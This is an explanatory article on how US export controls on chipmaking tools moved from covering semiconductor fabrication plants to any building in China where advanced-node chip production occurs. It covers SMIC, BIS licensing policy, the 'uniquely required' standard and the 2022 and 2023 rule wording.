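# Controlling chip production by site: how US export rules moved from fabrication plants to any facility where production occurs

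## How chips are made and how export rules reach a factory

US export controls on chipmaking restrict what companies may send to plants in China that make advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Some controls apply to particular machines, while others depend on what happens in the building where a machine will be installed. In October 2022, BIS described that building as a semiconductor fabrication facility that fabricates advanced chips. In October 2023, it changed the description to any facility where "production" of such chips occurs.

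Governments associate these chips with AI and military computing because large AI models and supercomputers need processing power that older chips cannot supply efficiently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rule that made the October 2023 change, links that power to weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance.

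### From design to packaged chip

Engineers first design a chip's circuit with specialised software, producing a file that specifies the pattern of every layer. This work requires offices and computers but no chipmaking tools. Many design companies own no factory and send the file to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs.

Process development means finding the recipe for a generation of chips, including which materials to lay down, in what order, how thick and at what temperature. Engineers can't work all of this out on paper, so they run trial wafers (thin discs of silicon on which the circuits are formed), inspect the results, adjust the recipe and run more. They then make small batches, called pilot runs, with a nearly final recipe to see how many chips on each wafer work. Once that share is high enough to be profitable, the plant moves to volume production. The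 EAR draw a line between "development" and "production" somewhere in this sequence, and its position matters a good deal to how the rules apply.

Volume wafer fabrication, the front end of chipmaking, takes place in a fab. Before it starts, a mask maker makes the masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer. In the fab, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film (photoresist) and a lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto it. Etching machines then remove material that the pattern leaves exposed, and deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator. Other equipment heats the wafer to remove defects, cleans it or polishes it flat. This cycle repeats for each layer. Early layers form the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and later ones form the metal wiring between them. Tolerances are tiny, and some deposition machines build up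 a film a fraction of a molecular layer at a time. BIS notes that a nanometre-sized speck of debris can cause a disabling short circuit in an advanced chip.

The back end turns the finished wafer into usable parts. Machines cut the wafer into separate dies, mount them in packages with electrical connections, and test whether the finished chips are good enough to ship. Chip companies often hire outside packaging and testing firms for this. Fabs also run tests, but they do so to check whether the etching and deposition machines are working properly.

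Packaging has recently become more like fabrication. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI hardware, consists of stacked memory dies joined by through-silicon vias. Making these vias, which are vertical connections through the silicon, requires precise etching that closely resembles front-end work.

Chip design usually happens at a separate site from the fab, often in another country. Packaging and final testing usually have their own sites too. Process development, pilot runs and volume fabrication tend to share a building because all three need clean rooms, chemical supplies and the same very expensive machines. Not all sites follow this pattern. BIS describes research fabs that may never make chips in volume, and sites that run several production lines for different generations of chip, only some of them advanced.

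### What counts as an advanced chip

The industry sorts chips into generations, or nodes, and names them in nanometres, but the number does not reliably indicate any physical dimension. One company told BIS that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and BIS agreed. For logic chips, BIS tied the term to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*.

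The legal category is the "advanced-node integrated circuit", which the October 2023 rule gathered into one definition. The current definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, covers three families of chip, and a chip qualifies if it meets any one criterion.

Logic chips, which compute, count as advanced if they use a non-planar transistor (one that rises above the flat surface of the silicon, such as a fin) or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less. NAND chips, which keep data when the power is off, count if they have 128 layers or more. One commenter objected to including NAND because anyone can buy it on the open market. BIS answered that it had set the layer count high enough to exclude the easily available kinds.

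Those two thresholds have stayed put since October 2023. The one for DRAM, a computer's working memory, has changed twice.

| Rule | A DRAM chip is advanced-node if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | a production node of 18 nm half-pitch or less |
| December 2024 | a memory cell area below 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
| January 2025 (current) | a memory cell area below 0.0026 µm², or a density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

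Half-pitch is half the distance between one repeated line and the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a fab could greatly increase density without crossing the 18 nm half-pitch threshold, by packing cells into a tighter layout or stacking dies. The half-pitch test also missed high-bandwidth memory. The bureau therefore switched to measuring cell size and density directly.

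The new numbers were meant to express the old standard in different units. In the usual DRAM layout, a cell covers six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. At 18 nm, that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 µm², which is the size the roadmap gives. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that DRAM sold as 18 nm did not match the roadmap's theoretical model, and changed the figures to cover those chips. The revised cell area of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nm by the same arithmetic. BIS says the revision brought under control DRAM plants that the December definition had left out.

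### Why a machine does not give away its use

Export rules depend on what a facility makes because some machines can make both advanced chips and mature ones (chips made with older technology, short of these thresholds). If the two needed entirely different machines, a list of forbidden machines would be enough. Some tools are specific to advanced chips. BIS found that the equipment it added to its control list in October 2023 is used, with limited exceptions, only to make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors.

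Most front-end tools have more general uses, since a fab needs machines to deposit, etch and clean whatever generation of chip it makes. In 2022, BIS controlled certain machines "capable of" filling tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. A commenter pointed out that factories had used tungsten deposition equipment for more than two decades, at nodes of 90 nm and larger. Another entry, for machines that lay a thin film of cobalt over metal wiring, also described equipment in wide use at 65 nm. BIS narrowed the tungsten entry and dropped the second entry, agreeing that it had missed its target. In many entries, it also replaced "capable of" with phrases such as "designed for", because a machine can be capable of much more than its buyers use it for.

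A lithography machine intended for larger features can also produce smaller ones through double patterning, in which a fab exposes the same layer twice with slightly offset patterns so that the second set of lines falls between the first. An exporter therefore can't tell from the machine alone which chips it will make, and has to know about the customer as well.

### Item, user and use

A US licence requirement can attach to a shipment in three ways, and one shipment can trigger several of them at once.

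Controls based on item and destination use the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical parameters. For example, equipment that coats wafers with photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet lithography needs a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is. This applies even if the Chinese plant makes only mature chips, though BIS reviews those applications case by case.

End-user controls apply to named organisations. Exports to foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence. In October 2023 BIS added 13 organisations to the list, saying they had used US-origin items to develop large AI models and AI chips for defence purposes. Exporters like this method because checking a name is quick. Several asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs it was concerned about, and complained that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach opposite conclusions.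 BIS said it generally shared the preference for naming organisations, but that any list would be incomplete and exporters would still have to investigate customers themselves.

End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for, whatever the item is. An exporter can send an ordinary deposition tool to China without a licence if it knows the tool will be used only in a building that makes mature chips, and no other restriction applies. The exporter needs a licence to send the same tool to a building where production of advanced-node chips occurs. This requirement can also cover goods that are not on any control list, such as screws and tubing. It depends on whether advanced-node production occurs in the building where the item will be used, which can be called the facility test.

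A company that needs a licence may apply for one, and BIS may grant it, so a licence requirement is not formally a ban. For chipmaking end uses in China, however, the October 2023 rule sets a presumption of denial. The rule instead presumes approval for customers headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of them. It also presumes approval where a foreign product outside US control would do the same job.

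### What an exporter "knows"

An end-use control depends on the exporter's information. If it applied only when sellers were certain of the end use, they could avoid it by asking no questions. The EAR therefore define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from warning signs that a seller chose to ignore.

A commenter asked whether a signed statement from the customer would be enough. BIS said that such a statement is good practice but not sufficient, because the exporter must weigh everything it learns in the normal course of business. Arranging not to find out, which BIS calls self-blinding, is itself a violation. A company also commits a violation if it keeps information from its executives so that they can later plead ignorance.

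The licence requirement can also apply earlier in the supply chain, depending on what the seller knows. Suppose a US firm sells a component to a factory in a third country, knowing that the factory will build it into a product bound for a prohibited use in China. That first sale requires a licence, and in BIS's view it makes no difference that the component becomes part of a foreign product.

Ordinarily, an exporter who honestly does not know that an item is for a restricted use needs no licence under an end-use control. BIS made an exception for the chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology on its control list. It requires a licence if the exporter knows that these items will be used to make chips in China but cannot tell whether the chips are advanced.

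### Machines made outside the United States

Many chipmaking tools never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It consists of several rules, each covering a particular combination of goods, destinations and users. BIS added two rules for chipmaking tools in December 2024.

Take an etching machine that a non-US company builds outside the United States, and suppose that it fits one of the listed technical descriptions. It falls under the destination-based version of the rule if any of the following is true:

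- The machine is the direct product of specified US technology or software, meaning that someone used that technology or software to make it.
- It came from a plant, or from a major piece of plant equipment, that is itself a direct product of such technology or software.
- It contains a part, such as a control chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The EAR apply only if the seller also knows that the machine is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

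The last item on the list matters most because modern chipmaking tools contain many chips. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are common enough in the world's fabs to presume that any chip has passed through at least one. A seller who finds even one chip inside a listed machine therefore has a warning sign to resolve before shipping.

Taken literally, this version claims US authority over nearly every advanced chipmaking tool in the world, but the exclusions narrow it considerably. No licence is needed when a tool ships from certain partner countries or from a country with equivalent controls, unless the shipper belongs to a company based in an arms-embargoed country. For those exempt shipments, Washington relies on other governments' controls. Japan added advanced lithography equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

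The second of the two rules depends on the customer. It first covered certain organisations on the Entity List, including 16 that BIS had just added because of their actual or potential support for China's advanced-chip production. A list of names is easy to check, but it omits any plant that BIS has not yet identified. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to any organisation, listed or not, located at a facility in China where production of advanced-node logic or DRAM chips occurs. The extension did not cover NAND plants. Since then, US control over a foreign-made machine, like control over an American one, can depend on whether production of advanced chips occurs at the facility receiving it.

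## 2020 to 2022: from the purpose of a tool to the building it goes into

Before October 2022, US controls on ordinary chipmaking tools depended mostly on the tool's purpose. Officials asked whether a tool would help China's military, or whether a fab needed it only for the most advanced chips. Both questions are hard to answer about a tool in a commercial fab that serves many customers and makes several generations of chips.

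### The military end-use rule and SMIC

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the military end-use rule for China, § 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in June 2007, largely because it could not see which products were reaching Chinese military programmes. Exporters needed a licence for certain goods they knew were for military use. The rule left out ordinary chipmaking equipment until 2020, when *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* added category 3B991 of the control list, which includes many general-purpose fab tools. The same revision extended the rule to military users in China and widened "military end use" to include anything that supports or contributes to making, operating or repairing military items. BIS would presume denial of any licence application.

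The exporter still had to know the purpose. A foundry's customers sell its chips on, so the seller of an etching machine can know that it will etch wafers without knowing whether any of the chips will end up in a missile. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which promotes the sharing of technology between civilian and military organisations, makes civilian and military uses harder to separate. BIS had been receiving only two or three applications a year for military end uses in China. It thought that exporters weren't applying because they expected a refusal, but sellers who saw no military purpose also had no reason to apply.

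BIS could avoid this problem by writing to a company and telling it that a particular export needed a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent one to Applied Materials, a large US toolmaker, about Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use in the letter, according to its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). SMIC had bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence.

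An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. On 18 December 2020, BIS added SMIC and ten related organisations to the Entity List, citing military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with organisations of concern in China's military industry. Any seller then needed a licence to supply them with any item subject to the EAR.

The licence policy was much milder than the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 77 organisations that day and presumed denial of all applications for 60 of them, according to its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). For SMIC, it presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and would review everything else case by case. SMIC had been making 14 nm chips since late 2019, according to Silicon UK's *US Mulls Fresh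 Restrictions On China's SMIC*, so the presumption of denial applied to its next generation of chips, while items for its existing 14 nm line were subject to case-by-case review.

### What "uniquely required" covered

BIS did not define "uniquely required", so exporters had to work out the meaning. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law-firm alert, starts from the word "required", which the EAR already defined for technology. Required technology is the part peculiarly responsible for reaching a given performance level, even if it also serves other levels. Orrick reads "uniquely" as adding exclusivity, since the word would otherwise be redundant. On that reading, the strict policy covers an item only if a fab can use it at 10 nm or below and not at any larger node.

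Orrick illustrates the difference with a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The engine is "required" for that speed even though it also drives the car at lower speeds. It would be "uniquely required" only if 300 miles per hour were the car's only speed.

Hardly any fab equipment works only at advanced nodes, since etching, deposition and cleaning machines work across many nodes. EUV machines, which BIS named, are the clearest candidates. BIS's informal guidance did not settle what "uniquely required" meant. According to Orrick, a senior official told industry representatives that a tool used both above and below 10 nm would escape the presumption of denial, but said on another occasion that "uniquely required" did include tools that also work at larger nodes. Exporters adopted the first, narrower reading. Tech Wire Asia's *The US is looking to shut all doors for Chinese chip manufacturer*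 (2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which one source said the restriction had become "effectively language that means nothing".

Two members of Congress had predicted this within three days of the listing. In a letter on the website of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio argued that nearly 95 per cent of the tools SMIC needed for chips below 10 nm could be reused from older generations. They took that figure from public comments by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. It is best read as a rough indication, because it describes how chipmakers reuse equipment, not how BIS would decide applications. McCaul and Rubio asked BIS to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" and to raise the threshold to 16 nm.

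A year later the Defense Department proposed a similar change, with a threshold of 14 nm. Fortune (2021) pointed out that "capable" would also include machinery used for less advanced components. Any BIS rule based on the tool alone would either control almost nothing, if it covered only tools with no other use, or stop much of the trade in equipment for mature chips, if it covered every tool that could make advanced ones.

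### What BIS licensed and what SMIC achieved

In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for November 2020 to April 2021. Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods* reported that BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, and granted more than nine in ten applications. According to Rubio and McCaul (2022), BIS denied less than one per cent.

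The $42 billion overstates what SMIC received, because licences generally last four years and the Commerce Department said that companies use only about half of them. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) puts the combined annual revenue of four US equipment companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne) from all their Chinese customers at $16.2 billion. Of the 188 licences, 121 were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because SMIC was on the list. The approval rate is more informative than the dollar value because it shows that BIS refused SMIC's suppliers very little, as one would expect from a strict policy that applied only to tools with a single use.

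Whether this counts as failure depends on BIS's aim. A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration told Reuters that the aim was to withhold leading-edge technology without needless harm to other exports, and that BIS had succeeded. Rubio and McCaul conceded that the listing was hampering SMIC at the leading edge, but complained that it had little effect on SMIC's overall output, noting that sales had risen 39 per cent in 2021.

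In July 2022, BIS tightened the policy by sending Lam Research and KLA letters telling them to stop supplying mainland China with equipment for chips below 14 nm. The previous threshold was 10 nm (TechNode, *US further tightens China's access to chipmaking equipment*, 2022). Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said the new requirement seemed to apply to logic chips and not memory (Hill, *U.S. Lashes China With Stricter Export Bans on Chip-Making Tech*). SMIC was then the only Chinese company producing at 14 nm (Caixin, *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear to China*, 2022). Applied Materials also received a letter, and the Commerce Department planned to turn the letters into a general rule (TechSpot, *US government strengthening China export bans chipmaking devices*).

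These measures did not keep SMIC at 14 nm. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, launched on 29 August 2023, contained a chip that SMIC had made with its 7 nm process, which was past the 10 nm limit that the 2020 policy was meant to enforce. A fab without EUV machines can make such small features with older deep-ultraviolet lithography by using double patterning and similar techniques. Rubio and McCaul had asked BIS to add deep-ultraviolet lithography to the items it would presumptively refuse to license.

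McCaul (2024), by then the committee's chairman, called SMIC's progress "a smoking gun" for a violation of export law. The chip alone doesn't prove a violation, because SMIC had been buying equipment lawfully for years, and McCaul suggests in the same letter that BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. BIS's order on Applied Materials is better evidence of unlicensed supply. According to the order, the company had 54 shipments of ion-implanting equipment, worth about $118 million in total, sent to SMIC through South Korea without licences between March 2021 and June 2022. The recipients included Semiconductor Manufacturing South China, the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced line. The equipment belonged to category 3B991, the broad class of general-purpose tools, so BIS would probably have reviewed a licence application case by case.

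### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the licence requirement to the factory where an item would be used. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added § 744.23 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This section required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knew that the item was for developing or producing integrated circuits at a fabrication facility in China "that fabricates integrated circuits" beyond set thresholds. BIS gathered those thresholds into a single definition a year later.

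Integrated circuits appear twice in that clause, and the thresholds apply only to the second mention, which refers to the chips the building fabricates. The chips that the exported item will help to make can be of any kind. A seller therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by showing that its machine would work on mature chips if the building also fabricated advanced ones.

BIS gave the military uses of advanced chips as the reason for the whole rule, but the clause did not mention a military purpose. An exporter no longer had to find out whether a given factory served the armed forces. BIS could apply the clause without tracing chips through their buyers, but the clause also covered some entirely civilian production, such as a plant making 14 nm chips solely for household electronics.

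Companies could not avoid the requirement by using licence exceptions, which normally let exporters make routine shipments, such as replacement parts, without applying each time. The rule already included the stricter treatment of listed chipmaking items, which need a licence when the seller cannot tell what a Chinese fab makes. A separate clause covered goods for making chipmaking equipment anywhere in China, regardless of the facility.

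BIS used the same facility wording to control the activities of "US persons", who include US citizens, permanent residents and companies. From 12 October 2022, § 744.6(c)(2) required them to get a licence before shipping or servicing items outside the EAR for use in such a facility. An American engineer would need a licence to repair a foreign-made machine there, even if the EAR did not cover the machine. BIS later explained that the provision did not extend to clerical work, such as arranging a shipment or preparing financial documents, unless the person knew of a violation.

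The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed licence applications according to who owned the plant. In its summary of the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS announced a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned facilities and case-by-case review for those owned by multinationals. It expected the new chipmaking end-use requirements to produce only 25 extra applications a year. Judging by earlier experience with military end uses, one reason for the low number may be that companies seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

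Rhodium Group estimated that the new controls could cost the four US equipment companies between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year, or roughly 9 to 32 per cent of their revenue from China. The low figure assumes that the United States restricts sales only to Chinese-owned fabs working at the controlled nodes. Even on the high estimate, about two-thirds of the companies' sales in China would continue. A control on every tool "capable of" making advanced chips would have blocked more of them.

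### One building, one facility

The rule did not say how large a "facility" was. Chip companies often put several fabs on one campus, under one address, so the answer decided how much of their business the rule would reach. BIS replied on 28 October 2022 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). The EAR already defined "facilities" as a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. BIS concluded that each building is a separate facility, and that a fabrication facility is the building where production at the restricted level occurs. (It excluded later steps, such as packaging and testing, that do not alter the technology level.)

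The question put to BIS described a campus where one building does 14 nm work and another does 28 nm work. Suppose a Chinese company on no US list owns the campus and orders two identical etching machines from a US supplier, one for each building. The supplier needs a licence to send a machine to the 14 nm building, and BIS will presume denial. The other machine needs no licence under this rule if the supplier knows it will be used only in the 28 nm building, even though both machines may go to the same legal entity at the same street address.

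Because a company's buildings on one campus can share an address, BIS required the parties to a sale to exercise enough due diligence to ensure that the item is used only for unrestricted fabrication. For the parallel control on US persons, BIS listed the evidence to consider: public information, what the item can do, proprietary market data and statements from the customer. A US person unsure about a particular fab could also ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

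If the restricted and unrestricted lines are in the same building, BIS says the building is subject to the control. The second etching machine then needs a licence, although it is the same machine and will still process only 28 nm wafers. So does everything else the supplier knows is for making chips on the 28 nm line, including spare parts and chemicals.

The outcomes differ slightly for goods not on the control list, because the stricter treatment of uncertain sellers does not apply to them. The table assumes that no other restriction applies, such as an Entity List entry.

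| Where the 28 nm line is, and what the seller knows | Etching machine in category 3B991 | Unlisted tubing |
|---|---|---|
| In its own building, and the seller knows the item will stay there | No licence | No licence |
| In its own building, but the seller cannot tell which building will get the item | Licence | Licence only if the warning signs amount to "knowledge" |
| In the same building as the 14 nm line | Licence | Licence |

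The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), updated that January, repeats both answers about buildings word for word and extends the controls to Macau.

BIS treated the whole building as restricted, so a fab would gain nothing by ordering a tool for its mature line and then using it on the advanced line a few metres away. A building's boundaries are also much easier for an inspector to identify than a production line's, because a fab can reassign an etching machine from one line to another. The building is still an odd unit from an engineering point of view, since two lines under one roof may share no machines, while two neighbouring buildings may share staff, suppliers and management.

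### What the building test gained and what it left open

The October 2022 rule made it much harder to get a licence to supply SMIC's 14 nm line. In 2021, a US supplier needed a licence to sell an ordinary etching machine for that line because SMIC was on the Entity List. The machine was not "uniquely required" for 10 nm, so BIS reviewed such applications case by case and nearly always approved them. After October 2022, the same application faced a presumption of denial, because BIS applied the stricter review policy of § 744.23 even where another licence requirement had a more favourable one.

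The change was even larger for a chipmaker that was not on any list. Before the rule, a seller could generally ship it ordinary equipment without a licence unless the seller knew of a military end use or had received a letter from BIS. Afterwards, the seller needed a licence if the equipment was going to a building that made advanced chips, even if BIS had not identified the company first.

The test's effectiveness depended on the seller's information about the site. A legal commentary on JD Supra (2022) warned that suppliers would probably struggle to find out exactly which building would use their products. A purchase order names a company and a delivery address, but these may not show which building the machine will end up in. The seller therefore relies heavily on the customer, who has an interest in naming the unrestricted building.

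Neighbouring buildings left a gap in the controls even when companies described them truthfully. McCaul complained in 2024 that only SMIC South faced a presumption of denial, and that BIS might license the same items for another SMIC facility joined to it by a "wafer bridge", a link for moving wafers between buildings. He cited the research firm SemiAnalysis as his source for the bridge. If wafers can cross between two fabs, a machine next door can do part of the work on an advanced chip without entering the restricted building. The rule also covered moving the machine into that building, as a transfer within China, but US officials would have to find out about the move.

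Timing also limited Section 744.23, which applied to what the exporter knew at the time of the export, re-export or transfer. If a company bought tools for a 28 nm building and converted it to 14 nm two years later, the original sale stayed lawful if the seller had not known of the plan. New deliveries to the converted building would need licences. The tools already inside would stay, as would the equipment SMIC had bought before 2020, much of which is still running.

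The word "fabricates" also caused difficulty. It clearly covers a plant that is making advanced chips, but it is less clear whether it covers a building where engineers are still developing an advanced process and have nothing to sell. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the clause to use "production" instead.

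## October 2023: from "fabrication" to "production"

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its revised rule on chipmaking tools, most of which took effect a month later. Much of the rule describes machines, down to the temperature of a deposition chamber. BIS changed only a few words in the clause about factories, but the change determines which buildings in China a US supplier has to ask about.

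### The old and new wording

Under § 744.23(a)(2), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the customer will use the item for and at which site. BIS kept the wording on use but rewrote the wording on the site.

| § 744.23(a)(2) | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the item | "Development" or "production" of integrated circuits | Unchanged |
| Type of site | A semiconductor fabrication "facility" | A "facility" |
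| Activity at the site | The site "fabricates" chips that meet the thresholds | "Production" of advanced-node chips "occurs" there |
| Country | China (and Macau from January 2023) | China or Macau |

BIS made the same substitutions in § 744.6(c)(2), the matching control on US persons. It wrote in the preamble that it was extending all of § 744.23 to every arms-embargoed country, but the factory clause still names only China and Macau.

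Under the 2022 version, an exporter had to determine whether the site was a semiconductor fabrication facility, and then whether it fabricated advanced chips. Since 2023, the only question about the site has been whether production of advanced-node chips occurs in that building, regardless of what kind of plant it is or what the owner calls it.

### Why BIS dropped "fabrication"

BIS gave its reasons in two nearly identical passages, one about US persons and one about exporters. Only the passage on US persons mentions a misreading that BIS wanted to end, in which some in industry took "fabrication facility" to mean only the clean room or production floor. A clean room is the sealed part of a plant where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, but the same building usually also has laboratories, equipment rooms and offices. Under the narrow reading, a supplier could sell an electron microscope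 for a laboratory one floor above the clean room and claim that it was not going to a fabrication facility, even if engineers used it every day to check wafers from the line below.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name anyone who held this view, and none of the 63 topics in its summary of the public comments describes it, so it is hard to tell how common it was. The view was never strong, because BIS had already said in its October 2022 guidance that it meant the whole building. The 2023 wording is very close to that guidance, so BIS in effect moved the guidance into the regulation, where an exporter can't dismiss it as an official's opinion.

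BIS also preferred "production" because the EAR already defined it, while "fabrication" would have needed a new definition. The EAR defines production as all production stages, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly and testing.

The EAR definition of "production" includes assembly and testing, so a plant that only packages advanced chips would have become a production site. BIS therefore added an exclusion for back-end steps that do not alter a chip's technology level. The EAR treat "development" as separate from "production", and BIS explained that a building where only development occurs falls outside the control. The earlier term, "fabricates", had no such counterpart, and a pilot line that etches 7 nm test wafers is fabricating something whatever stage the work has reached. BIS presents the point about development as a clarification, but the new wording may cover less than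 the old in such cases.

Elsewhere it covers more, and that was the main purpose. BIS wanted to reach sites where "important late-stage product engineering or early-stage manufacturing steps" take place, even if the volume fab is somewhere else. It had research fabs particularly in mind. The new clause reaches them in two steps:

- A building qualifies if any covered stage of advanced-node production occurs there. The quantity of chips is irrelevant.
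- Once the building qualifies, the clause covers items for developing chips there as well as items for producing them.

A research group in such a building therefore needs licensed supplies, even if its own work is years away from production.

BIS also wanted the control to keep applying to individual buildings. Without the words "semiconductor fabrication", readers might have taken "facility" to mean a whole campus, so BIS repeated in the preamble that it meant buildings.

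### A building that the old wording arguably missed

A hypothetical Chinese chipmaker that is on no US list has two buildings. In one, it makes 7 nm chips in volume. The other is an engineering centre with a small clean room, where engineers work on a 7 nm chip whose process recipe is already settled. They find out why too many copies fail, adjust the product so that the volume plant can make it reliably, and run the first few batches for a customer before handing the job over. The centre now orders an ordinary deposition machine from a US supplier.

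Under the 2022 wording, the supplier could argue that it needed no licence because an engineering centre is not a semiconductor fabrication facility, or because the centre only prepares 7 nm chips for fabrication elsewhere. Neither argument was safe, since the centre does produce wafers carrying 7 nm circuits. But a more cautious competitor might have applied for a licence and lost the sale, and both companies could have cited the text to defend their decisions.

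Neither argument works under the 2023 wording. Product engineering and manufacture are stages of production, these are advanced-node chips, and the type of building doesn't matter. The supplier needs a licence, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The same applies if the centre wants the machine for a 28 nm product.

If the centre did only development work, it would fall outside the clause, so whether the clause covers it can depend on whether those first customer batches count as production. BIS did not offer a test for distinguishing the last development run from the first production run.

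### How far it is still an end-use control

The factory clause is still formally an end-use control. It applies only if the exporter knows that the item is for developing or producing integrated circuits, so an item with another use needs no licence under this clause, even if it goes to a restricted building. Suppose a company makes 14 nm chips in one wing of a building and solar cells in the other. A deposition machine for the solar wing falls outside the clause because a solar cell is not an integrated circuit. BIS told a commenter that the control does not generally cover solar cells or batteries just because their makers use semiconductor equipment.

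If the same machine were used on a 28 nm chip line instead of for solar cells, it would need a licence, even though it would still do no work on advanced chips. Once an item is for making chips of any kind, the licence requirement depends on the activity in the building, not on the node that the machine serves. This was already true of a fab with mixed lines in 2022. In 2023, BIS removed the remaining condition that the building be a particular type of factory.

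The neighbouring clause, § 744.23(a)(4), is closer to an ordinary end-use control. It covers listed items for making front-end chipmaking equipment anywhere in China, so the exporter has to know what the customer will make but not what else happens in the building. A replacement pump for an etching machine already in operation falls outside (a)(4) because it does not help to make a new machine. The exporter then has to check the factory clause, and whether that clause covers the pump depends on which building the etching machine is in.

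A maker of equipment for testing finished chips argued that a "location-specific control makes no policy sense" for such equipment, because a tester has no bearing on the features that make a chip advanced. BIS agreed and cited its January 2023 guidance in support of the back-end exclusion.

The same argument would seem to apply to the etching machine on a 28 nm line, which has no bearing on the 14 nm chips made across the corridor, but BIS gave it no such relief. This is presumably because a fab could move the etching machine across the corridor and make advanced chips with it, which nobody can do with a tester. If so, the location test is a precaution against diversion inside the building, though it also stops sales of tools that would never be moved.

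BIS sometimes blurred this distinction in its replies. Several commenters worried about goods on no control list, such as basic materials. BIS answered that it had no general end-use control on sending these goods to China if they were destined only for making non-advanced chips. Read alone, this answer would exempt tubing for a 28 nm line in the same building as a 14 nm line. But the regulation covers "any items" for chipmaking at such a building, so an exporter would be unwise to rely on BIS's answer.

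### What US persons may ship and service

The control on US persons deals with goods that the EAR do not otherwise cover, and its legal basis is odd. Section 744.6 forbids US persons to support certain weapons programmes and military intelligence activities without a licence. It also lets BIS give notice that a particular activity could amount to such support. Paragraph (c)(2) gives such notice to US persons, stating that work connected with advanced-chip production in China could support weapons of mass destruction. A commenter objected that no US ally had told its own citizens anything similar.

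In 2023 BIS consolidated nine overlapping paragraphs into three. Under the new wording of the main one, (c)(2)(i), a US person needs a licence to ship or service an item not subject to the EAR if they know that it will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility where production of advanced-node chips occurs. BIS added the words "if you know" after a commenter asked whether knowledge was necessary. It also specified that servicing includes installation. A companion paragraph covers chipmaking items going to buildings whose technology level the US person does not know.

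This control applies only to facilities that belong to an organisation headquartered in China or Macau, a limit the exporters' clause lacks. A US service company could therefore repair an ordinary foreign-made machine in a Korean-owned advanced fab in China without needing a licence under (c)(2)(i). A US exporter sending an item subject to the EAR to the same fab would still fall under § 744.23.

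The last of the three paragraphs, (c)(2)(iii), covers foreign-made equipment that meets the technical descriptions BIS had just added to its control list. A US person needs a licence to ship such equipment to China, whoever the customer is, but needs one to service it only at a facility where advanced-node production occurs. BIS said it wanted to avoid restricting service at plants making older chips.

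The table shows the combined effect of these provisions on a US company dealing with a Chinese-owned plant. It covers cases where the machine is outside the EAR, the company knows which chips the building makes, and no other restriction applies.

| Activity | Advanced-node production occurs in the building | The building makes only mature chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ship an ordinary machine | Licence | No licence |
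| Service an ordinary machine | Licence | No licence |
| Ship a machine matching the new list | Licence | Licence |
| Service a machine matching the new list | Licence | No licence |

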